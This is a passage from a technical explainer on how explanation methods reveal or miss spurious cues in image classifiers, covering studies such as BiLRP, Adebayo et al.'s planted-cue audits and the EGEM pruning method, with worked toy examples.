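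A heatmap shows which pixels mattered to a decision but not why. To address this, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) split each heatmap into several in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. Their method searches a middle layer of the network for groups of directions that capture different patterns relevant to the decision, then computes a heatmap for each group. For a picture classified as "basketball", it produced four heatmaps, which highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

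Chormai and colleagues tested the method on an ImageNet network that uses watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons. They extracted four groups of directions for the class, one of which captured the watermark. They measured how well that group's relevance distinguished pictures with the watermark from pictures without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy clusters. The researchers expect a larger advantage for cues whose position varies from picture to picture.

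The separate heatmaps offer another way to repair the model, by subtracting the watermark's excess contribution from the carton score. Chormai and colleagues tried this on pictures of cartons and of four classes that the network often confuses with them, such as crates and envelopes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton pictures lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The subtraction raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points without retraining. Retraining the network's last layer raised it by 4.8 points but required artificial examples of the watermark.

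### Explaining why two images are similar

The methods described so far explain class scores, but many foundation models produce only a numerical representation of each input. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, by Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, examines these representations directly. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

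Its main tool, BiLRP, explains why a model represents two images as similar. The measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies each unit's activations for the two images and adds the products. Suppose a representation has one unit for lungs and one for lettering. If one X-ray activates them at 1 and 3, and another at 1 and 2, the similarity is 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, of which 6 comes from the lettering.

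BiLRP then traces each unit back to the pixels in both images. If Φ_k(x) is the activation of unit k for image x, then

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every pixel score in the first image by every pixel score in the second, which gives a score for each pair of pixels. In the example, the pair formed by the lettering in one X-ray and the lettering in the other would receive a score of 6. Two images have too many pairs of pixels to display, so the researchers add up the scores within small patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most. BiLRP doesn't need labels or a particular task, so an auditor can use it before anyone has built a classifier on the model.

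Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, in a simulation of the early COVID-19 pandemic. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection, of which 342 showed COVID-19 and 193 did not. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) of 88.6%. It classified all the NIH test images correctly, but on the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it misclassified 40% of the negative images as COVID-19.

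BiLRP showed that the model represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both images had written annotations. Heatmaps of the finished classifier helped explain its false positives. The classifier treated annotations in the upper right corner of the NIH images as evidence against COVID-19. The negative images from GitHub had different annotations, so the classifier often misclassified them as positive.

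The 40% figure is imprecise because the test set contained only 25 negative images from GitHub. The classifier got ten of them wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%. An auditor who knew each image's source could also have found the problem by comparing accuracy between the two sources, but the explanations revealed it without that information.

CLIP is a general foundation model that learned to match images with their captions. Text in an image often helps with this matching, and CLIP turned out to rely on it. Kauffmann and colleagues built a classifier on CLIP for eight kinds of truck. It was right on 85.0% of 400 test pictures, more than classifiers built on three other models. But the explanation method BiLRP showed that CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers added a logo of this kind to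 every test picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%, and more than half of the errors were now other vehicles labelled as garbage trucks. The classifiers built on the other three models lost less than one percentage point.

BiLRP showed that the foundation models CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins responded to people holding fish in the pictures. The classifier built on BarlowTwins was 83.1% accurate on the original pictures, but 75.6% accurate on pictures with people after the researchers reweighted the classes to make a person's presence less predictive of the kind of fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such flaws more to the training method than to the data. BarlowTwins, for instance, learns to represent different crops of the same photograph similarly, and a person in the middle is often enough to match the crops.

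The researchers repaired CLIP by removing the groups of units in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. With five groups removed, the truck classifier was 85.2% accurate on the original pictures and 85.0% accurate on those with the added logo. Removing 20 groups lowered both figures to 81.2%. Developers who repair the foundation model do not have to repeat the repair for every classifier they build on it.

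### A defect detector that failed on cleaner pictures

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied detectors of manufacturing defects, which learn from pictures of flawless products and flag new pictures that look different. A simple one, D2Neighbors, measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between a new picture and the most similar training pictures. They selected five of the 15 product categories in a public collection (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood) because the detector did well on them. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92.

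Heatmaps of the pixels highlighted mainly the defects, along with some of the background, and an auditor might well have accepted them. The researchers then explained the same decisions by frequency, from low (gradual changes in brightness) to high (fine detail and noise). Software can convert a picture into frequencies and back without loss, so adding this conversion in front of a detector leaves its decisions unchanged. The squared distance between a new picture x and a training picture u then splits exactly into one term for each frequency:

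‖x − u‖² = Σ_k (v_kᵀ(x − u))²

where v_k is the pattern that represents frequency k. This breakdown showed that part of the anomaly score came from high frequencies, such as the individual hairs of a toothbrush or the grain of the wood, rather than from the defects.

Suppose a defective product has a squared distance of 10, of which 6 comes from the defect and 4 from fine noise, and the detector raises an alarm above 8. If the noise disappears, the distance falls to 6 and the detector misses the defect. The researchers produced this effect by resizing the pictures with a better method, which smooths out fine noise. The average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.67 for wood but only from 0.92 to 0.91 for pills.

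BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* points out that either more or less noise can make a detector fail. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a neural network instead of raw pixels, also saw its score fall from 0.92 to 0.85 after the same change. Blurring every picture, both in training and in use, brought D2Neighbors back to 0.93 and PatchCore to 0.96.

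### Whether the inspected data contained the cue

In each of these cases, the researchers explained the model's behaviour on inputs that contained the cue:

| Cue | Where it occurred in the inspected data |
|---|---|
| Copyright tag | About a fifth of the horse pictures |
| Plain strips from padding | Pictures of aeroplanes against the sky |
| Watermark in Chinese characters | Training pictures of cartons |
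| Written annotations | X-rays from both sources |
| Logo | Pictures of garbage trucks |
| People | Pictures of certain kinds of fish |
| High-frequency noise | Product pictures before the change of resizing |

These successes show that explanations can reveal a cue that accuracy does not, provided that the cue is present in the inspected data. None of them involved a hidden strategy. Anders and colleagues write that accidental cues can be found because they occur in some of the original training samples. Chormai and colleagues inspected training pictures rather than validation pictures for this reason, a choice that the buyer of a third-party model does not have.

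The defect detector comes closest to an exception, because the frequency-based explanations revealed its weakness before the shift occurred. This was possible because the detector relied on high frequencies that were in the data until the shift removed them. The animal classifier has the opposite problem, since the tag first appears after deployment. Explaining the buyer's clean pictures by frequency, or splitting their heatmaps into concepts, would not reveal the tag because the pictures don't contain it.

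Some of the cues were also known in advance. Anders and colleagues had described the carton watermark and the garbage truck logo before later studies used them. Successful cases cannot show how often explanations miss a cue. Measuring that requires controlled tests in which experimenters plant a cue without telling the auditor what it is.

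## The case that explanations miss cues nobody suspects

In a controlled test of this kind published in 2022, Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly, Hal Abelson and Been Kim planted cues in training data, confirmed that the resulting models depended on them, and examined whether explanations revealed the cues. They concluded that people can use explanations to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, but that explanations rarely lead anyone to suspect one. Later studies have mostly supported this conclusion about unsuspected cues. They have also found that people and some explanation methods can miss a plainly visible cue.

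Adebayo and colleagues wanted to resolve a conflict in earlier work. Some demonstrations, such as one of a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, suggested that explanations were good at exposing flaws, but several user studies had found that people struggled to find flaws with them. Adebayo's team points out that in the successful demonstrations, the researchers often knew or suspected the cue beforehand. The copyright tag on the horse photographs is an exception, because nobody had noticed it until heatmaps highlighted it.

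### Models with a planted flaw

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. To build models with flaws like this, they added a cue to the training images of only one class. They used three cues: a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible. Because they knew where each cue was in the image, they knew what a correct heatmap should highlight.

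They trained models for three tasks: grading arthritis in knee X-rays, recognising ten breeds of dog, and sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, as radiologists do when they assess bone age. In the bone-age task, the cue marked the pre-puberty group.

A model may ignore a cue in its training data, so the researchers ran a cue test on each one. They took clean images that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured how often the answer changed to that class:

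spurious score = P(answer with cue = j | answer without cue ≠ j)

Here j is the class that had the cue in training. If adding the tag moved 90 of 100 such X-rays into the pre-puberty group, the score would be 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues in every class.

### Measuring what heatmaps reveal

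Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures of how useful an explanation method is to an auditor. In the formulas below, E_F(x) is the flawed model's explanation for input x, and E_N(x) is the normal model's. S is the similarity between two explanations, and g is an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | S(E_F(x_cue), g) | The flawed model's explanation highlights the cue when the input contains it |
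| Cause for concern (CCM) | S(E_F(x_clean), E_N(x_clean)) | On clean inputs, the flawed model's explanation looks normal, so it gives no warning |
| False alarm (FAM) | S(E_N(x_cue), E_F(x_cue)) | On inputs with the cue, the normal model's explanation looks like the flawed model's, so an auditor might reject a sound model |

K-SSD applies when an auditor knows the cue and has inputs that contain it, while CCM applies when the auditor has only clean inputs, like the buyer of the animal classifier. In the toy network described earlier, the flawed and pruned versions had identical contributions on every clean picture, so their CCM would be 1.

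For heatmaps, the researchers calculated S with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 if they are identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

They tested four attribution methods, including the input gradient described earlier. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over 50 copies of the picture with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. The bone-age models with the tag gave these results:

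| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The K-SSD values support the first part of the conclusion. When an image contained the tag, the flawed model's heatmap was moderately or highly similar to one that highlighted only the tag, with values from 0.47 to 0.76 on knee X-rays and from 0.71 to 0.88 on dog photographs.

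Heatmaps were much worse at showing the blur. K-SSD was between 0.13 and 0.21 on hand X-rays and no higher than 0.35 on any task. Even an auditor who suspected a blur would therefore have had trouble confirming it. These figures warrant some caution because the paper's appendix also lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for the same models under a similar but undefined label.

### Whether clean heatmaps give a warning

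Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps of clean inputs do not reveal reliance on the tag, but the CCM values do not clearly support this. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the flawed model's heatmaps looked different from the normal model's. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, produced heatmaps that looked much alike for the two models.

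A visible difference might still be useless to the engineer, who has one model and no normal version to compare it with. The difference may also have nothing to do with the tag, because two networks trained separately can reach the same answers with different parameters, and their heatmaps may differ even if neither uses a cue. CCM does not include a comparison between two normal models, which would show how much difference to expect. The claim that users get no warning therefore depends more on the experiment with human participants than on this measure.

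Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that the measures can also score random noise almost the same as a perfect explanation. They created artificial heatmaps for a classifier of hearts and ovals in which a stripe was the cue. Heatmaps designed to point perfectly to whatever the model used had a K-SSD of 1.000 and a CCM of 0.991, and heatmaps of random noise had a K-SSD of 0.965 and a CCM of 0.996. Without a random-noise baseline, a reader cannot tell whether a high score means a good explanation.

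Adebayo and colleagues had measured a similarity of almost zero between two random images. The two groups may have scaled their heatmaps differently, since SSIM includes constants that depend on the assumed range of pixel values. The result for random noise suggests that a rule of thumb from one experiment may not apply to another, though it does not prove that the scores for hand X-rays were inflated. Cardozo and colleagues also argue that explanations contain information about cues that people cannot see, but that information would not help an auditor who inspects heatmaps by eye.

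### False alarms

A heatmap can also highlight a cue that the model does not use. Adebayo and colleagues measured this directly with a variant of the false alarm measure, FAM-GT, which compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal heatmap for the flawed one:

FAM-GT = S(E_N(x_cue), g)

If a method raised no false alarms, its FAM-GT would be much lower than its K-SSD. For the input gradient and the tag, the gap was small or even reversed:

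| Task | K-SSD (flawed model) | FAM-GT (normal model) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On the dog photographs, heatmaps resembled a heatmap of the tag alone slightly more for the model that largely ignored the tag than for the model that depended on it. Every method scored above 0.4 on every task. FAM was also generally higher than CCM, which the researchers interpret as showing that heatmaps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal a cue that is absent from the inputs. Because SSIM scores are hard to compare, the size of the gap between FAM and CCM means little, but the two models' scores on the same measure are close enough to be a concern.

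In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) found similar false alarms with a different measure. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays after adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. They then counted how many of the cue's pixels were among the 10% the heatmap rated most important. Guided backpropagation gave similar results whether or not the model relied on the cue. This may be because, according to earlier research cited by Adebayo and colleagues, such methods produce much the same heatmap whatever the parameters in the network's higher layers. A method that hardly responds to what the model has learned would also give the high CCM and FAM values in the bone-age task.

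Other heatmap methods did better than gradients. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP, which estimates how much each region of a picture contributes by hiding parts of it and observing how the output changes. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the vertical lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions on its own heatmaps, had the most balanced results. But the test images contained the cue, and a program scored the heatmaps using the cue's known location. The experiment therefore shows that good methods can highlight a cue, but not whether a person would recognise it as a flaw.

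An auditor who sees a highlighted tag should therefore run a cue test before rejecting the model. For anyone using heatmaps to confirm a suspicion, Adebayo and colleagues also advise choosing inputs that contain the cue and explaining the score for the class associated with it. A heatmap for another class might not show the cue.

### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues chose TCAV as their concept-based method. It starts from a direction v_C for the concept, which a simple classifier finds in the same way as the cue direction in projective compensation. The method then calculates

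sensitivity = ∇_h f_k(h) · v_C

where h is the vector of activations for an input and f_k is the score for class k. The result measures how much the score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept. TCAV repeats the calculation for many inputs of the class to obtain an overall score.

In the toy network, the horse score is a₂ + 3a₃, so its gradient with respect to the two activations is (1, 3). The tag direction is (0, 1), and the sensitivity is 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. The gradient is the same for every picture, so the method would reveal the model's use of the tag even in a horse picture without the tag, where a heatmap would not. But to find the tag direction, the auditor first has to name the tag and supply examples of it.

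For hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the parts that matter in assessing age, including the finger joints, the forearm bones and the wrist. The researchers calculated TCAV scores for these clinical concepts and for the planted cues. TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those cues, but it was less reliable for the blur. It also produced fewer false alarms than heatmaps did. When the researchers compared only the clinical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the flawed and normal models. This doesn't prove there was no difference, but an auditor who looked only at those scores would have had little reason to suspect a tag.

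Letting software propose the concepts may not solve this problem. Adebayo and colleagues tried one such method, ACE, which divides images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Even if an auditor names the right concept, TCAV may miss it. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* describes a classifier that had learned, without anyone planting a cue, to associate medical instruments with normal images of the digestive tract. TCAV rated the instrument concept as insignificant for the normal class, but a method that draws a separate heatmap for each concept pointed to the instruments. The researchers then pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from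 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. The pasted instruments could have covered some signs of disease, but the changes in both classes fit a model that uses instruments as a sign of health. The heatmaps also show that explanations can sometimes raise a suspicion when the cue is in the data.

For the third family of methods, Adebayo and colleagues ranked training examples by their influence on the model's error on a test input. The calculation estimates how this error would change if one training example counted slightly more:

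influence of x_i on x_t = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

Here ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the error on x with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The calculation takes a lot of computation and can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers applied it to a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

If the test X-ray contained the tag and the model relied on it, more of the top-ranked training examples also had the tag. An auditor who already knew about the tag could use this to confirm that the model relied on it. Without that knowledge, the ranking could be falsely reassuring. A common check is to count how many of the top examples belong to the same class as the test input. The flawed model did better on this check than the normal one, presumably because every training image with a tag belonged to the same class.

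### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then tested what people do with these explanations. They told one group of participants about possible cues and left the other uninformed. On the recommendation scale described earlier, which ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the median ratings were:

| Participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Flawed model, uninformed | Flawed model, informed |
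|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the flawed model, giving it a median rating of 2. Informed participants with heatmaps gave it a 3, although heatmaps had highlighted a known tag well in the earlier measurements. A method can therefore highlight the cue without leading people to reject the model.

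Uninformed participants who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the normal model a 4 and the flawed one a 3. Adebayo and colleagues mark the flawed model's lower ratings as statistically significant, so these explanations may have made some people more hesitant even without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the researchers reasonably decline to call it a rejection. Participants shown influential examples gave both models a 3, so the examples did not help them tell the models apart.

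Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and some of these are odd. For example, informed participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed model higher than the normal one. The participants' backgrounds also varied widely, with 30 machine learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people who had no familiarity with machine learning. Experienced auditors might have done better, particularly with training examples, which take some knowledge to interpret. The result is good evidence that explanations do not reliably lead a mixed group to reject a flawed model, but weaker evidence about specialists.

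### When people see the cue and accept it

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), a study from TU Dresden, casts doubt on the suggestion, from TCAV's success with informed participants, that a warning and a concept-based explanation might be enough. In the study, 59 people saw pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's judgement of whether each situation was dangerous. The explanation consisted of five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, this implied that the AI was using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

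An instruction video had warned participants that if the pictures were too similar, the AI might fail in other situations. They rated the AI from 0 to 100 in 128 trials. Keeping a relevant feature the same raised the rating. For example, the average rating was 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same and 48.5 when that distance varied. Ratings should have been lower when the irrelevant background stayed the same, but they averaged 55.0, compared with 53.6 when the background varied, and the difference was not statistically significant.

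This average did not come from two opposing groups cancelling each other out. Of the 59 participants, 40 (67.8%) were largely indifferent to the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same, and only five (8.5%) preferred it to vary. When the person's distance varied, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, although this is the pattern a shortcut would produce if the AI tracked the scenery instead of the danger. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the features in the pictures mattered to them, rather than what the AI had learned.

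The participants were novices, and neither the AI nor its explanations were real. The warning was also a general one to watch for overly specific explanations, whereas Adebayo and colleagues told their informed group about potential cues. Even so, the repeated backgrounds were easier to notice than most real cues would be, and the general warning was apparently not enough.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* also found concept-based explanations less useful than the 2022 ratings might suggest. Its 240 participants tried to identify which attributes of artificial images a model used. Those who only compared inputs with the model's predictions did better than those who received concept-based explanations. This fits the case for cue tests, which also compare inputs with predictions.

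Heatmaps did no better in a more recent experiment that used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind many of the Berlin groups' discoveries. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to compare heatmaps from face-recognition models. One model had learned from balanced data. Two others had learned from data in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front.

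When the fair model was paired with the one whose dark-skinned faces were all frontal, participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance. In the other pairing, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time. The statistical test may overstate the certainty of these figures if it treated one person's repeated choices as independent. The flaw Rodrigues and colleagues studied is also harder to detect than a tag, because missing poses leave no mark on a face for a heatmap to highlight. But participants could compare the biased model with a fair one, which someone auditing a single model cannot do.

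Professional knowledge does not necessarily solve the problem either. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which biased models made clinicians' diagnoses much less accurate. The explanations showed plainly when a model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in a patient over 80. Clinicians who saw them still did not regain the lost accuracy, although they presumably had the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

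The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that clinicians generally rate heatmaps favourably in surveys, but more rigorous studies show less benefit. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% got worse. The study measured diagnosis rather than the detection of cues, but it is a reason to distrust an audit that relies on how convincing people find the heatmaps.

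### Planted cues and other kinds of data

Adebayo and colleagues had to plant cues to know for certain what a correct explanation would be. Their flawed models relied heavily on these cues, with spurious scores above 0.85. Accidental cues may have a weaker effect, as the copyright tag did on the neural network in the horse study. A model that also uses valid features would probably produce more normal heatmaps on clean inputs, so an accidental cue could be harder to suspect than a planted one. Planted cues are also simpler than many real ones. If sick patients are usually photographed in a different position, for instance, the difference could affect the whole image in ways unlike a tag or a blur.

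Needing to know the cue in advance is a problem beyond this experiment. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, notes that techniques for detecting bias often look for one type of bias and rely on prior knowledge or labels for it.

All three of the original tasks used images, and Adebayo and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to other data. They cite work on text in which the success of attribution depended on the task, the cue and the dataset. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports that, in hate speech detection, explanations that score the words of an input identified individual biased predictions well but were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. An auditor's decision about whether to deploy a model is closer to the second task.

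## The case for removing every strategy the audit did not confirm

An auditor who cannot count on explanations to reveal an unsuspected cue could change the model without looking for the cue. An ordinary explanation audit leaves a model unchanged unless someone finds a fault. Linhardt and colleagues instead propose weakening every part of the model that played no role in the decisions whose explanations the auditor accepted. The buyer of the animal classifier would not have to think of copyright tags, because no approved photograph would have activated the part of the network that detects them.

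The proposal is meant for users in this buyer's position, who have only clean inputs and have found nothing wrong with the model. Most repair methods cannot help them. Class Artifact Compensation, described earlier, starts from examples of the cue. Other methods retrain a model to do better on the kind of input it handles worst, such as tagged cats, so they need examples of that input. Linhardt and colleagues point out that a repair that acts only on detected cues leaves the model unchanged when nobody can detect one.

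### From the objective to a scaling rule

Their method is called Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM). "Exposure" means the model's sensitivity to changes in its input, including changes that never occur in the clean data. EGEM looks for new parameters θ that minimise

E[ ‖R(x, θ) − R(x, θ_old)‖² + Ω(θ) ]

E is the average over the clean inputs x. R(x, θ_old) is the explanation of the original model's decision on x and R(x, θ) is the explanation after the change, so the first term is small if the reasons for the model's decisions stay the same. Ω measures exposure. A model whose output didn't depend on its input would have no exposure, but its explanations would be completely different from the original's. Leaving the original model unchanged would preserve its explanations, but also all its exposure, including any to copyright tags.

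Solving this directly for a deep network is impractical, because both terms depend on all the parameters in complicated ways. Linhardt and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately and use a property that several attribution methods share. In layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the relevance that unit i receives from unit j in the next layer has the form

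R_ij = a_i ρ(w_ij) d_j

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j. The function ρ increases with the weight and is zero when the weight is zero. In the simplest methods, it is the weight itself. The factor d_j accounts for the layers above. For the product of gradient and input, it is the derivative of the model's score with respect to the input of unit j. The researchers treat d_j as constant while they adjust the weights.

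They define the exposure of a connection as ρ(w_ij) d_j, the same product without the activation. A unit that stays at zero on every clean input contributes nothing to any explanation, but its connections still have exposure. With the simplest ρ, the objective for a single weight w becomes

E[ (a_i w d_j − a_i w_old d_j)² + λ (w d_j)² ]

where λ sets how much exposure counts against faithful explanations. The weights do not vary from input to input, so they can move outside the average:

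(w − w_old)² E[a_i² d_j²] + λ w² E[d_j²]

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = w_old · E[a_i² d_j²] / (E[a_i² d_j²] + λ E[d_j²])

If a_i and d_j are statistically independent, E[a_i² d_j²] equals E[a_i²] E[d_j²], and the factor E[d_j²] cancels. The new weight is then c_i times the old one, with

c_i = E[a_i²] / (E[a_i²] + λ)

This factor ranges from 0 for a unit that never activates on clean inputs to nearly 1 for a unit that is often strongly active on them. It is one half when the unit's average squared activation equals λ. Because the factor is the same for all of a unit's outgoing connections, software can multiply the unit's activation by c_i instead of changing the weights. In image networks, units that apply the same detector at different positions share one factor. BIFOLD calls this "soft pruning", since ordinary pruning deletes units or connections.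 Once λ is fixed, the user only has to run the clean inputs through the network and record the activations, without retraining.

The final rule no longer contains an explanation. The auditor's approval determines which inputs enter the average, and the rule then uses only their activations. In practice, EGEM preserves more than the explanations confirmed, because a unit that is active on approved pictures keeps its influence even if the explanations gave it almost no relevance.

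### The rule in the toy network

In the toy network from the earlier section, the horse score is a₂ + 3a₃ and the network answers "horse" above 1.5. The horse detector a₂ is 2 for a horse, and the tag detector a₃ is 1 for a tag. Suppose that half of the buyer's clean pictures show horses and that λ = 0.5. Then

E[a₂²] = ½ × 2² + ½ × 0² = 2, so c₂ = 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8

E[a₃²] = 0, so c₃ = 0 / (0 + 0.5) = 0

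| Picture | Original score | Score after pruning | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean horse | 2 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | Horse |
| Clean cat | 0 | 0 | Not a horse |
| Tagged horse | 5 | 0.8 × 2 + 0 = 1.6 | Horse |
| Tagged cat | 3 | 0 | Not a horse |

The buyer has corrected the classifier's score for the tagged cat without seeing a tag. The result would be much the same if the tag detector responded weakly to other lettering. For example, if a₃ were 0.2 on one clean picture in ten, c₃ would be about 0.008 and a tagged cat would score about 0.02.

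However, the clean horse now passes by only 0.1. With λ = 1, c₂ would drop to 0.67, a horse would score 1.33, and the network would miss every clean horse. It would also miss them all at λ = 0.5 if only a tenth of the clean pictures showed horses, because a horse would then score 0.89. Linhardt and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same number of clean images for each class.

### When one unit serves two strategies

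In the toy network, one unit detects horses and another detects tags. Real networks may not separate them so neatly. Suppose instead that the first unit, b₁, adds up the evidence for horses and tags, while the second, b₂, responds only to horses:

b₁ = a₂ + a₃, b₂ = a₂, horse score = 3b₁ − 2b₂

This network gives every picture the same score as before. On clean pictures, though, both units are 2 for horses and 0 for cats, so with λ = 0.5 both get a factor of 0.8. A tagged cat has b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. Its score falls only from 3 to 2.4, so the network still classifies it as a horse.

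PCA-EGEM, the researchers' extension, solves this by pruning combinations of units. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the clean activations vary most. For an activation vector **a** with the clean average **ā**, and for each direction U_k, the method calculates

h_k = U_kᵀ(**a** − **ā**)

It multiplies each h_k by c_k = E[h_k²] / (E[h_k²] + λ) and converts the result back into activations:

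**a**_new = **ā** + Σ_k c_k h_k U_k

In the example, the two units always rise and fall together on clean pictures, so all the variation lies along the direction (1, 1), which gets a factor of 0.8. The direction (1, −1), where the units move apart, has no variation and gets a factor of 0. The clean average is (1, 1). After pruning, the clean horse has activations (1.8, 1.8) and a score of 1.8, and the tagged cat has activations (0.6, 0.6) and a score of 0.6, so the network now classifies both correctly.

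The tag still has a small effect, since a clean cat would score 0.2. The tag raises b₁, and part of that change lies in the direction that the horse detector needs. Projective compensation, the repair described earlier, could remove the tag's direction completely, but only if the auditor already knew that direction.

### Tests with a cue the user never saw

Linhardt and colleagues used only clean images to refine networks whose training data had contained a cue. They used up to 700 correctly classified images per class, repeating some if a class had fewer than 700. They then tested the networks with the cue added to every test image.

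| Task | Cue | Result with PCA-EGEM |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Three-pixel mark | Almost the same accuracy with and without the mark |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | Coloured patch | More than 10 points higher with the patch, and no loss without it |
| Cartons against crates, envelopes or packets (ImageNet) | Watermark and web address | Highest accuracy with the cue in two of the three pairings |
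| Mountain bikes against tandems (ImageNet) | Grey frame | No gain over the original |

On the digits, every refinement method the researchers tried recovered most of the roughly 30% of accuracy that the original network had lost because of the mark. Accuracy stayed within 4% of the original clean accuracy, with or without the mark. On the harder skin lesion task, no method completely removed the effect of the patch, and only PCA-EGEM improved accuracy on images with the patch by more than ten percentage points.

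On the mountain bike task, none of the methods improved accuracy on pictures with the frame. The frame had only a small effect on the original network, and the refined networks became worse at recognising bicycles, which cancelled out any gain from ignoring the frame. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that refinement doesn't always help, and that users should decide according to how much clean accuracy they can give up. The ImageNet results are also less precise than the others. Each task had only 50 test photographs per class, plus a mirror image of each, so small differences between methods mean little.

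Two of the competing methods changed only the network's last layer. One fitted new weights to the labels of the clean images, and the other approximated the original network's outputs with smaller weights. Both were less reliable than PCA-EGEM, possibly because the last layer is the wrong place to intervene. For the skin lesions and the mountain bikes, images with and without the cue were easiest to tell apart in layers near the input.

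### Why more training on clean data may not help

Training the model further on clean data, known as fine-tuning, may not make it forget the cue. On the skin lesions, fine-tuning all the layers gave the best clean accuracy of any method, but accuracy on images with the patch stayed virtually the same as in the original network. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that training on a limited set of clean images that lack a feature is not enough to remove that feature from the model.

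The toy network shows why. Training changes a weight in proportion to the gradient of the error, and for the weight of the tag detector this is

∂error/∂w₃ = (∂error/∂score) · a₃

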